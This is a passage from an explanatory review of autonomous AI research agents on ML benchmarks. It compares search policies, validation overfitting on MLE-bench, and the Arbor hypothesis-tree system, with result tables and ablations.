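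Toledo and colleagues stress that the search policy and the operators have to suit each other. The policy alone seems to have mattered little. *ScienceFlow* (2026), a Huawei paper about a similar agent, reports that advanced search policies brought only marginal benefits when the agent kept AIDE's operators. The agent can easily return to an earlier node in this setting, since each node is a saved program.

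Agents on MLE-bench, the benchmark that contains these competitions, usually get equal time, often 24 hours, instead of equal calls or tokens. They see only a validation score, while the medal depends on hidden test data. *AIRA₂* (2026), Meta's follow-up work, describes how agents that choose programs by validation score eventually overfit to it, so a longer search can make the final result worse. It also identifies slow experiments and weak operators as limits on search.

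The new agent runs experiments on several GPUs at once, evaluates more consistently, and replaces the fixed operators with ReAct agents that can debug their own code. On 30 competitions, its average percentile rank was 81.5% after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72. The more consistent evaluation apparently stopped the decline, but tripling the time added only 1.6 points.

Changing the model can have a larger effect than changing the search. *MARS* (2026) reports that Toledo and colleagues' agent won a medal 20.0% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31.1% with Gemini 3 Pro, a gain of 11 points. The 47.7% comes from a different test, and the 31.1% has an error margin of 4.4 points, so the gains are not strictly comparable.

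### A tree of ideas with larger gains

The strongest evidence for a tree in this kind of work comes from Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*. Their system, Arbor, keeps a tree of research ideas, with broad directions near the root and specific changes below them. A cycle works as follows:

1. A coordinator, which is a long-running model, reads the tree and adds a few new ideas under one node.
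2. Separate agents each test one idea in their own copy of the best program so far and score it on development data.
3. Each agent returns the score and a short lesson about what happened.
4. The coordinator adds the lesson to the node and updates the summaries of the nodes above it.
5. If the best new program also beats the current best on held-out data, it becomes the new starting point. The coordinator abandons directions that the results have ruled out.

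Arbor can return to any idea in the tree, but every test starts from the current best program, not the one originally used for that idea. The tree is therefore more a record of what the system has learned than of its earlier programs.

Jin and colleagues compared Arbor, running Claude Opus 4.6, with Anthropic's Claude Code on the same model and OpenAI's Codex on GPT-5.5. Each system had 48 hours per task. In the table, lower is better for the first two tasks. For the two data tasks, the score is higher when an agent often fails a generated problem at first but solves it within four attempts.

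| Task | Starting point | Codex | Claude Code | Arbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer design (training steps) | 3,325 | 3,325 | 3,287.5 | 3,237.5 |
| Model architecture (final loss) | 1.098 | 1.083 | 1.033 | 1.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, improving a command-line agent | 69.8% | 73.6% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| BrowseComp, improving a search agent | 45.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 67.7% |
| Generating search questions | 5.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 18.0 |
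| Generating maths problems | 1.0 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 20.8 |

Arbor had the best result on all six tasks, and its average relative gain was more than 2.5 times that of either rival. It used between 20 and 43 million tokens per task, which Jin and colleagues describe as comparable to the other two systems' usage. The budgets were therefore equal in hours but only roughly equal in tokens.

One part of the scoring favours Arbor, which decides which programs to accept using the same held-out evaluation that produces the final results. Every accepted program has therefore already done well on the final test, partly by luck. This could explain Arbor's lead on Terminal-Bench, where it solved 41 of 53 tasks and Codex solved 39.

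It can't explain the result on BrowseComp, where Arbor led Claude Code by 14 points on 300 questions and the coordinator had accepted only three programs. Without further changes, the improved search agent also rose from 25.5% to 31.5% on one other benchmark and from 61% to 69% on another.

The held-out check was still useful for scoring candidates. The six trees had 249 nodes in total, of which 61 beat the starting program on development data, but Arbor accepted only 25. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Code had the highest development score (75.0%) but a lower held-out score than either Codex or Arbor.

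Arbor does well with a coordinator, which seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that managers make teams worse. The two systems differ in several ways, including the model, and Arbor's coordinator passes each lesson on to the agents that later work in the same direction. Arbor also outperformed a single agent on a set of 22 machine-learning competitions from MLE-bench. With GPT-5.5, Arbor won medals in 86.4% of them and Codex in 68.2%.

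Jin and colleagues then removed parts of Arbor on the same competitions, using Claude Opus 4.6.

| Version | Competitions with a medal |
|---|---|
| Full Arbor | 18 of 22 |
| No tree: every idea hangs directly from the root | 14 of 22 |
| Tree, but lessons don't pass upwards | 12 of 22 |

The tree without shared lessons did slightly worse than a plain list of experiments, much as the Budget-Aware Value Tree lost to majority voting when it had no scores. The gap between 12 and 14 could be chance, since there were only 22 competitions. The gap between 12 and 18 is better evidence that the lessons made the tree worth using.
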